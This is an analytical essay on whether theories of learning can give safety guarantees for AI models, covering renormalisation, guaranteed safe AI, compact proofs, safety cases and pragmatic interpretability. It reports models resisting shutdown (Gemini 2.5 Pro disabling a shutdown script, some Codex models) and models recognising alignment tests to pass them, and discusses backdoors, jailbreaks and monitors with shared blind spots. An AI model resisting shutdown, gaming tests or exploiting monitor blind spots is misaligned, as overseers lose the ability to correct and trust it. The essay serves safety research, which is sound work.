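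Greg Yang and colleagues tested the rule in 2022 by training transformers of several widths on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as width increased. Under μP, the best base learning rate stayed nearly constant, so a developer could find it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues note that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well. The derivation assumes infinite width, but the width of real networks is much smaller than the size of their datasets. Later work suggests that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width increases and approximately determine the best settings.

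This is a prediction about networks that nobody has trained yet, and alignment researchers would like similar predictions about goals and dangerous skills. But only the setting that gives the lowest average loss transfers, and experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks with similar average performance can still behave very differently on new kinds of input.

### What learning mechanics offers to safety

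Simon and colleagues make modest claims about safety. They think some form of regulation will probably be necessary, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory that identifies the relevant variables, mechanisms and organising principles of large models could help with reliability, oversight and control, though they do not propose a particular variable for regulators to use. They add that humans will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems, even if AI systems could eventually work out the theory themselves.

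Their other claim concerns mechanistic interpretability, which relies on several assumptions that researchers rarely prove:

- Features correspond to directions in the space of a network's activations (linear representability).
- A feature or circuit sits in a particular part of the network (locality).
- Each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity).
- Complex computations are built from simpler ones (compositionality).

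With a theory of learning, researchers could derive these assumptions from the data and the training process, and determine when they hold. This would matter for safety if, for example, an auditor searched for a deceptive circuit with a tool that assumes locality. If the computation were spread over the whole network, failing to find a circuit would be little evidence that the network isn't deceptive. Simon and colleagues also hope to explain why circuits form, as evolution explains the anatomy that biologists describe.

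They do not expect their theory to explain what a network's features mean. It is hard even to write a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and they consider a quantitative theory too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. For this reason, their analogy treats learning mechanics as physics, far from the psychology of models, and interpretability as the biology that connects the two. What learning mechanics can contribute to questions about goals therefore depends on interpretability succeeding as well.

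They want the theory to be explicit about its limits, and they expect it to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the cases that matter to them. This is awkward for safety, because a network in which somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger, could well be a special case. An engineer who wants to train a good model can ignore such cases much more safely than an auditor can.

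### How renormalisation sorts details

Renormalisation offers a more systematic way to decide which details to ignore. The procedure is easiest to see in a long list of independent random numbers from the same distribution. Add the numbers in pairs and keep only the sums. This is the coarse-graining, since it halves the list and discards the difference within each pair. Then divide every sum by $\sqrt2$, which is the rescaling and returns the spread to its earlier value. If $\kappa_1$ is the mean, $\kappa_2$ the variance, $\kappa_3$ a measure of asymmetry and $\kappa_4$ a measure of how heavy the tails are, one step gives

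$$\kappa_k' = 2^{\,1-k/2}\,\kappa_k .$$

After ten steps, each remaining number combines 1,024 of the originals. The mean is 32 times as large, the variance is unchanged, the asymmetry is 32 times smaller and the tail measure is 1,024 times smaller. The mean is therefore relevant, and the asymmetry and tail measure are irrelevant. Physicists call the variance marginal because it neither grows nor shrinks. The bell curve centred on zero is a fixed point, because another step leaves it unchanged. Many different distributions with zero mean approach it, and physicists call this universality.

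In a network, the directions can be patterns of output across inputs, known as modes. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) applies the method to very wide networks, where each mode has an eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ that measures how strongly the network favours it before seeing data. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the learning coefficient.) Given $n$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, such a learner recovers roughly the fraction

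$$\frac{n\lambda_k}{n\lambda_k+\sigma^2}$$

of each mode. With a thousand examples and $\sigma^2=1$, it recovers 99% of a mode whose eigenvalue is 0.1 but only 1% of one whose eigenvalue is 0.00001. The second mode is practically indistinguishable from noise. The theory therefore removes the unlearnable modes a few at a time and adjusts the noise level to account for them, which in the simplest case means adding their eigenvalues to $\sigma^2$. It stops at the first learnable mode. For data whose eigenvalues fall as a power law, the result reproduces known scaling laws.

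This calculation describes the outputs of an ensemble of trained networks, so it yields a claim about the typical case. Greenspan and colleagues want to use the same sorting of details to inspect one trained model, with a tool they compare to a microscope with a dial. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, already have something like a dial in the size of the dictionary. With a small dictionary, a researcher may find a single feature for "scientist", and with a larger one, separate features for Einstein and Turing. But a sparse autoencoder gives no bound on the effect of what it leaves out.

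### The guarantee they want

The missing bound would come from separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing a chosen coarse quantity. Let $c$ stand for the coarse variables that the description keeps, $s$ for the fine ones it discards, and $X$ for an observable that matters for safety. The guarantee would then read

$$|X(c,s+\delta)-X(c,s)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\delta\in S,$$

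where $S$ contains the permitted perturbations in the irrelevant directions. In words, no such perturbation can change $X$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Greenspan and colleagues explicitly include improbable and potentially catastrophic perturbations. If they could prove this for a real model, dangerous behaviour could not hide in the discarded details, at least as far as $X$ measures it.

They concede in a footnote that, although they would prefer a strict bound, they can reasonably expect only a probabilistic statement about how coarse and fine variables vary together. A strict bound can be much larger than a probabilistic one. Suppose a description discards 10,000 directions, and each can move $X$ by at most 0.001. If the directions push up or down independently at random, their combined effect is typically about 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is less than one in 100,000. If they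 all push the same way, the effect can reach 10. So 0.5 would be an excellent probabilistic bound, but a strict bound would have to be twenty times as large and might be useless.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption for a trained network. The argument for μP relies on a gradient step lining up many small changes so that they add instead of cancelling. An attacker who can search for inputs can similarly line up small effects. A useful worst-case guarantee would need a reason why this cannot happen in the irrelevant directions.

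The choice of $X$ matters too, since a bound on the average loss could still hold if the model committed a rare act of sabotage. Greenspan and colleagues suggest using probes of safety-relevant behaviour as observables. To do this for deception, researchers would first need a probe that measures it reliably.

Even in physics, a quantity that shrinks under coarse-graining is not always safe to ignore. In a simple model of a magnet below its critical temperature, the magnetisation is $M=\sqrt{-r/u}$, where $r$ is negative and $u$ is the strength of an interaction. In more than four dimensions, $u$ is irrelevant, meaning that it shrinks at every step of coarse-graining, but setting it to zero would make $M$ infinite. Physicists call such a quantity dangerously irrelevant, and Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features among the ways their programme could fail.

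### Fixed points and the choice of scale

Networks may lack two further ingredients that physicists often have, a fixed point and a small number of relevant directions. A fixed point explains why many different systems behave alike at large scales. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must have one, or why a small number of relevant directions should suffice. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) provide some encouraging evidence in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They study weakly nonlinear networks trained on power-law data, sort perturbations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and find a kind of universality governed by a fixed point when data are plentiful. They had to replace the scaling dimension, a standard concept in physics, with what they call scaling intervals. Their theory concerns learning curves, which are averages, so it does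 not provide the bound on $X$.

The other ingredient is a natural scale. For image generators that work by removing noise, the noise level is an obvious candidate, because they settle the overall composition first and textures later. Language models have no obvious candidate. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier blog post on the same idea, lists width, depth and some scale in the data as competing options whose relationship is unclear. A poor choice makes even well-understood systems hard to describe. If a physicist coarse-grains a two-dimensional magnet by removing some of its atoms, the exact description of the remaining atoms includes interactions over long distances. Deleting those interactions makes the description manageable but no longer exact.

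Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge these uncertainties and propose starting with a toy model, trained on synthetic data whose hierarchy of coarse and fine structure is known. To support their guarantee, an experimenter would have to fix the observable, the scale and $\varepsilon$ before testing. She would then search the irrelevant directions for the perturbation that changes $X$ most, since random perturbations would test only the probabilistic version of the guarantee. She should also plant a circuit that rarely switches on but strongly affects $X$. A sound method would either classify the circuit as relevant or give a larger $\varepsilon$.

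The choice of task also matters. *Renormalization Redux* reports promising experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but warns that the results are unlikely to extend to models that need richer learning. MNIST is unusual in that simple correlations between pixels are enough to learn it.

### Two toy experiments from 2026

*Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (June 2026) comes close to the proposed set-up. It studies a simplified network without attention, trained to fill in missing symbols in artificial sequences. A Markov chain generates the sequences, so each symbol depends only on the one before, and the statistics of the data are known exactly. The paper defines an order parameter that can be measured as a signal passes through the layers, and checks whether it responds as renormalisation predicts when the statistics of the data change.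 It does not yet track how perturbations decay, which is the experiment most relevant to the guarantee and the paper's next step.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026) applies the method to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Because neurons have no natural positions, the method measures how strongly pairs of them interact through the loss and arranges them in a line so that the interaction weakens with distance. It then merges neighbouring neurons into blocks and fits a map from the original interactions to the coarser ones. From this map it calculates five exponents that describe how measured quantities change near the transition, and these agree with direct measurements to within 1–10%.

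That is good evidence that coarse-graining can capture something real about how a small network learns. But both directions in the fitted map are relevant, so there is no irrelevant direction whose influence could be bounded. The measurements also come from an ensemble of training runs, whereas an auditor has one model. Neither experiment tests the $\varepsilon$ guarantee.

A reader of *Renormalization Redux* raised the broader worry that training may produce something with specialised parts, while methods from statistical physics work on uniform matter. The reader imagined a scientist who has chemical measurements from every point in a tiger, with the positions scrambled, and wants to predict the animal's behaviour. A method from statistical physics might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but the reader questioned whether it could discover cells and tissues or put the tiger back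 together.

One of the post's authors replied that although physics does not handle tigers well, it does handle some other irregular systems well. A semiconductor, for example, has a regular crystal as its background, with scattered impurities that change how it conducts. To study one spot, a physicist can describe the few nearest impurities individually and treat the distant ones as noise. The author hopes to describe a network's behaviour in the same way, as a few messy local circuits on top of a renormalised background. For this to help with safety, researchers would need to know which circuits to treat individually, and choosing them by average influence would miss the rare ones.

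## The case for worst-case and mechanism-level guarantees

A circuit that rarely switches on is an awkward special case for renormalisation, but it matters most to people who want worst-case guarantees. They can accept that a physics-style theory predicts averages accurately and still deny that averages can show a model is safe to release. Their reasons are that one failure may be irreversible, that adversaries and optimisation both push a system towards the inputs on which it fails, and that a capable model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

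### Why averages may not be enough

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites many researchers who fear that advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently disempower people. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of ten million. These failures would barely affect its average performance, and testers who try a million tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users then give it 100 million tasks, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000. Average frequency is a reasonable measure for ordinary faults, which a developer can repair after the first complaint, but for an irreversible failure it matters whether it happens even once.

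Adversaries are another reason a bound on average harm may not be enough. Let $h(x)$ be the harm a model does on input $x$. A typical-case assurance bounds $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[h(X)]$, the average harm over some distribution $P$. Someone trying to break the model instead searches for the $x$ that makes $h(x)$ largest, and that maximum can be very large even when the average is tiny. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although evaluators had studied it for several months. They add that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

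Optimisation can have the same effect without malice. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets top marks from an automatic checker. Somebody who checks a few random plans will probably miss these, but a system that searches 50,000 plans for top marks will find about five. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The premise about testing concerns the distribution $P$. Tests measure behaviour on test inputs, and a model that can distinguish those from real use can behave well on all of them. More tests would only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Deceptive alignment is the extreme case, but the distribution can also shift without deception. A self-driving car may drive a million test miles safely and then meet human drivers who have grown used to such cars and cut in front of them more aggressively.

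Some of these premises have better support than others. Jailbreaks show that people can find failures that evaluators missed. The claim that one failure could be irreversible is a forecast, and its likelihood depends on what the model can do and what it has access to. A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if something also leads it to act differently in use. Still, someone who accepts all three premises has good reason to want either a bound that covers every input or an account of the model's internal computation, since neither relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use.

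### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give AI systems the kind of quantitative assurance that people expect for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their proposal needs a world model $M$, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification $\varphi$, which says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks the system against both. In a simple case, the verifier would prove that

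$$\Pr_M[\text{the system violates }\varphi]\le\varepsilon .$$

For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather and the possible behaviour of other drivers. The specification would be a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. While the car is driving, monitors would check that the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

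Each component can be more or less rigorous. The weakest verifiers run improvised tests. Stronger ones automatically search the system's inputs and internal states for failures, and the strongest prove a bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee requires at least a verifier that can be stopped at any time and still give a bound on how much it has left unchecked.

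The verifier can check an AI's output without an explanation of how the AI works. If an AI translates a program from one language to another, a proof that the two programs do the same thing is valid whatever the AI's motives were. This is one way to avoid the problem of deceptive alignment, at least for outputs that a proof can cover. Such proofs currently take a lot of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to automate much of it with AI systems that are trained only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover.

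They do see a use for theories of learning. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and they credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with reducing the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They name Watanabe's work among the theories that might justify extrapolating from a limited set of tests to a wider range of conditions. But they expect the most capable systems to need a world model as well, because any extrapolation from tests depends on assumptions about the inputs the system will receive.

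### Open-ended tasks

A specification for a chatbot is much harder to write than one for a car. Suppose the chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on countless facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A simpler proxy for harm might work in ordinary conversations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

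Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy proven safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This guarantee accounts for model error, but it can be weak. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in a million.

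They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That seems plausible, but people can't audit a model encoded in a network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest specifying a set of things each person might do and verifying safety for all of them. For a chatbot, that set might have to be so broad that hardly any useful advice could be verified as safe.

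Their most general reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a world model where one is available, but it does not show that open-ended tasks can have one. In its 2024 sketches of how developers might argue that a model is safe, Anthropic said it was probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee an AI system's real-world safety. It preferred a clear, checkable argument that would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows probabilistic bounds, so part of this disagreement is about how much of the argument has to be a proof.

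### Compact proofs

If a full model of the world is out of reach, researchers can still try to prove something about the network itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for a very small transformer that receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

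The model has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. Each extra number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64, which rules this out for larger models. Gross and colleagues therefore reverse engineered the network to find shorter proofs. They found that its attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, then copies whatever it attends to. If the largest two numbers are 31 and 30, most of the attention goes to 31, and the model outputs 31.

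Their proofs use this knowledge to avoid checking every input. For example, they showed that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the other sequences built from them. The shortest proofs also replace whole parts of the network with simple approximations. A proof has to assume that any part it does not account for does as much damage as possible.

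| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also approximate parts of the network | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without separating averages from small variations | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts of a proof that Gross and colleagues could not shorten also seemed to be the ones they did not understand. The last two rows show how much a single piece of understanding can improve a proof. Some parts of the network barely vary with some of the input numbers, and a proof that treats their average separately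 from the small variations around it certifies twice the accuracy for about the same work.

Accuracy of understanding matters too. Among proofs of the same length, those with a more accurate approximation of the attention pattern gave tighter bounds. This suggests using proofs to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. An explanation that sounds convincing but misdescribes the network should give a looser bound or a longer proof.

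Gross and colleagues found that the method worked poorly with what they call structureless noise. Four matrices multiplied together determine the attention pattern, and the product has one component about 620 times as strong as the next. Keeping only this component loses very little. To save more computation, they tried approximating each matrix separately. Each error was small, but they had no argument about how the errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy they could prove too low to be useful.

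Depth would make this worse. Suppose each of 40 layers can enlarge or shrink an error by 10%. Without more information, a proof must allow for a 45-fold increase. But if half the layers enlarge the error and half shrink it, the error ends up smaller than it started. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable explanation for why errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability alone will not fix the bounds.

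These proofs make worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts of the network, but they bound its average accuracy over all inputs. With 16.8 million equally likely inputs, a bound of 95.3% leaves room for about 790,000 wrong answers, and an adversary needs only one. To rule out every failure, a proof would have to certify accuracy above 99.999994%. The same template can handle scores other than accuracy, such as whether an output is dangerous, but a loose bound would be of little use for a rare danger.

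### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about noise with "typical-case heuristic guarantees". The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, has been developing arguments of this kind. The idea goes back to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. For any two random quantities,

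$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\kappa[X,Y],$$

where the covariance $\kappa[X,Y]$ measures whether $X$ and $Y$ tend to be large together. A heuristic argument sets the covariance to zero until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. The result is a best estimate, which further arguments can revise. A proof, by contrast, would have to allow for every covariance that it could not rule out.

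*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that the approach can work for a network with random weights. The goal is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, which is usually done by running many inputs through the network and averaging the results. The paper's method instead starts with the distribution of the inputs and, without running any, calculates how each layer changes the means, the covariances and, if needed, higher-order measures of how the neurons vary together. These are the cumulants that renormalisation also uses. The method mostly treats cumulants beyond a chosen order $K$ as zero.

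Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the average squared error of the estimate shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. At small enough errors, the fastest version needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to $n$. In experiments with a width of 256, it was about a thousand times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most detail did worse than sampling. The advantage grows when estimating the probability of a rare output, which is the centre's main reason for pursuing the method.

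This resembles the physics-style theories mathematically but describes a single network. Most theories of wide networks fix an input and average over random weights, so they describe a population of networks. Wu and colleagues fix the weights of one network and average over inputs, which physicists call a quenched average. This is more useful for a safety argument because the developer will release one particular set of weights.

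However, the presumption of independence is itself a typical-case assumption, and the error bound is an average over random draws of the weights. Even with random weights, the error no longer shrank with width when Wu and colleagues removed two adjustments, one of which handles repeated appearances of the same neuron. Training makes it harder to know what can be neglected because it lines up small effects, which is also why it threatens renormalisation's bounds. The parts of a backdoor or a deceptive plan would also work together, and an argument that left out the connection would treat them as noise.

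Safety engineers know a simple version of this problem. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful input in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same input only once in a million. If they have the same blind spot, both will miss the same one input in a thousand, and an attacker who finds such inputs can get past them every time. One in a million is a good estimate for someone who knows nothing about how the monitors are related, but it is not a safe basis for releasing a model that might exploit a shared blind spot.

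Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has good guarantees only for random networks. They also used it to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected for low loss, and a random remainder. They expect that finding the structured part will require a record of training. Neyman and colleagues at the centre had conjectured in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that, given such a record, reasoning about a network's mechanisms can always match or beat any other estimation method. If that is right, a theory of how training produces structure would be useful even to people who distrust averages, because it would show where the presumption of independence is likely to fail.

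### Reservations from the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy also wants a theory of this kind to provide guarantees. She leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents that could support proofs about alignment. Around the end of 2024, she reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched developmental interpretability as a research programme. She called the programme one of the most interesting research agendas in alignment and said her reservations were minor.

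Kosoy thought the central object of study should be generalisation, meaning how a network extends what it learned to new cases, and was not convinced that it should be phase transitions. Alignment methods have to generalise correctly, and she wanted to know what conditions would guarantee this, or at least prevent catastrophic failures. Singular learning theory might explain generalisation whether or not phase transitions are important.

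The founders listed several ways their focus on transitions might fail. Most of the important structures might form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent to sort through. A transition might involve most of the network at once, so researchers would again have to interpret the whole network. Or the structures might form in separate transitions, with no way to combine them into an account of the final model.

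Kosoy also thought singular learning theory lacked two pieces. The first was a proven link between its ideal Bayesian learner and gradient descent. Because ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, she suggested replacing it with a tractable algorithm that approaches it in the limit, and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long the algorithm takes. This quantity would be the computing-time counterpart of the learning coefficient, which governs how much data the ideal learner needs. The second missing piece was an explanation of what makes neural networks special among the singular models the theory covers. She wrote that with both pieces, singular learning theory would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

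### Safety cases for training

Developers have also begun to ask for stronger assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

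OpenAI's guidelines give some idea of what the company would accept as evidence. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a safety case should cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so OpenAI treats that possibility as a practical concern. A colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

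This is good evidence that a leading developer no longer considers testing just before release sufficient. The measures Bu describes are layers of testing, containment and review and include no proof about the model, so they are not evidence that anyone can supply the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues want. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He fears that companies will act as they did before, but with formal approval.

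Part of the difficulty, according to Long (2026) in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, is that safety engineers usually argue that a system is safe under stated operating conditions, and they usually consider its intended use, not attacks. Neither convention suits a general-purpose model well, because millions of people can ask it for anything and some of them try to break it.

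## The view that experiments are enough

Many people who work on AI safety test models, look for the cause of whatever goes wrong, fix it and test again. They want neither a macroscopic theory nor a proof. A theory of learning may interest them, but they doubt they would learn anything about a model from it that they couldn't find out faster by experiment.

### What would anyone use the theory for?

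In 2024, a reader of a dialogue introducing singular learning theory said they could not think of a use for the theory that seemed both plausible and considerably useful, though they admitted to knowing the field only slightly. The introduction had cited a small transformer whose training researchers had divided into stages, partly by estimating the LLC. The reader answered that anyone who wants to know when a model learns something can test copies saved at different points in training. They argued that experiments could have settled the relevant questions in all the cited cases without the theory, so those cases were poor evidence that the theory would help where experiments can't.

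The critic also doubted that phase transitions are good moments to watch. Like the founders of developmental interpretability, the critic worried that transitions might be too frequent or too spread out to be useful. Known transitions are not very sudden, the critic said, guessing that each takes up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale. By that estimate, a transition that began at step 100,000 of a million-step run would last until at least step 200,000.

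A mathematician who works on the theory replied that it matters for the same reasons that understanding Bayesian learning does. Engineers train a network rather than designing it as they would a bridge. In the theory's idealised picture, training selects parameters that are probable given the data, so anyone who wants to control the result has reason to study that selection. Because of underspecification, good scores on safety tests may not be enough to single out a model that does what the developer intended. The mathematician expects the same theory to apply to fine-tuning and to what a model learns from its prompt.

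On this view, the researchers chose questions for the small experiments that other methods could also answer, so that they could check their instrument. The mathematician also pointed to a 2023 prediction that a network's complexity would sometimes fall while its loss hardly changed, which later experiments confirmed.

This is a good reason to study learning, but it does not identify a use, and the mathematician conceded that the theory had yet to prove useful. The critic accepted that the theory had made some correct and non-trivial predictions. A better prediction of how models behave, even in a limited class of cases, would change the critic's mind considerably. That seems a fair standard, and singular learning theory could in principle meet it.

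### Pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who study mechanisms have had similar doubts about their own work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the new approach, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" (a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the problem), and try the simplest methods first.

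The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had partly repaired the test while understanding little of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field far more effort to develop, did no better.

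Google DeepMind's team had already stopped expecting sparse autoencoders to lead to full understanding. It spent much of 2024 on them, partly trying to reproduce a network's activations with less error, but could not say what a given error meant in practice. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

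The other reason for the change is that models have become better experimental subjects. Some now deceive users, exploit flaws in their rewards or recognise tests, so researchers can study behaviour that used to be hypothetical. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This experiment found a fix for one model but didn't show which others it would work on, and another group later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

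None of this rules out a macroscopic theory. Google DeepMind would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked. One reader objected that this attitude could steer people away from important discoveries, since Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. But it thinks researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

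### Is detailed understanding out of reach?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that a detailed account of a large model may be intractable. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave out these cases, which are often where the risks arise.

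They also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from higher-level properties, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracking molecules. They favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Their support for coarse description fits macroscopic theories, but their point about rare cases counts against such theories. A theory that predicts a few averages is even shorter than a list of circuits and leaves out even more of the exceptions.

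The argument from size is weaker when an explanation has to cover only one property of a model. For instance, researchers have claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This explanation fits in one sentence, and it correctly predicts that removing the direction will make the model comply. An auditor might similarly need to understand only how a model deceives people, if it does. Nobody knows whether deception in a very capable model would have such a short explanation.

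### Automated work on known failures

Trial and error has recently become much easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. Each training run lasted about half an hour, after which the agent saw the scores and tried again, for up to two days.

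The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. If a model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, training has closed the fraction

$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

of the gap. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of it. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving on some tests and neglecting another.

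For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and nearly all the simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour showed an improvement. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of many noisy scores.

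In a further experiment that was closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents could outperform human researchers on another alignment problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

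The agents needed no theory of why their methods worked. This is strong evidence that experiments can make a lot of progress on failures that people can recognise and score. But Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has nothing to optimise if a failure is unknown, or too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each trial slow. And Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

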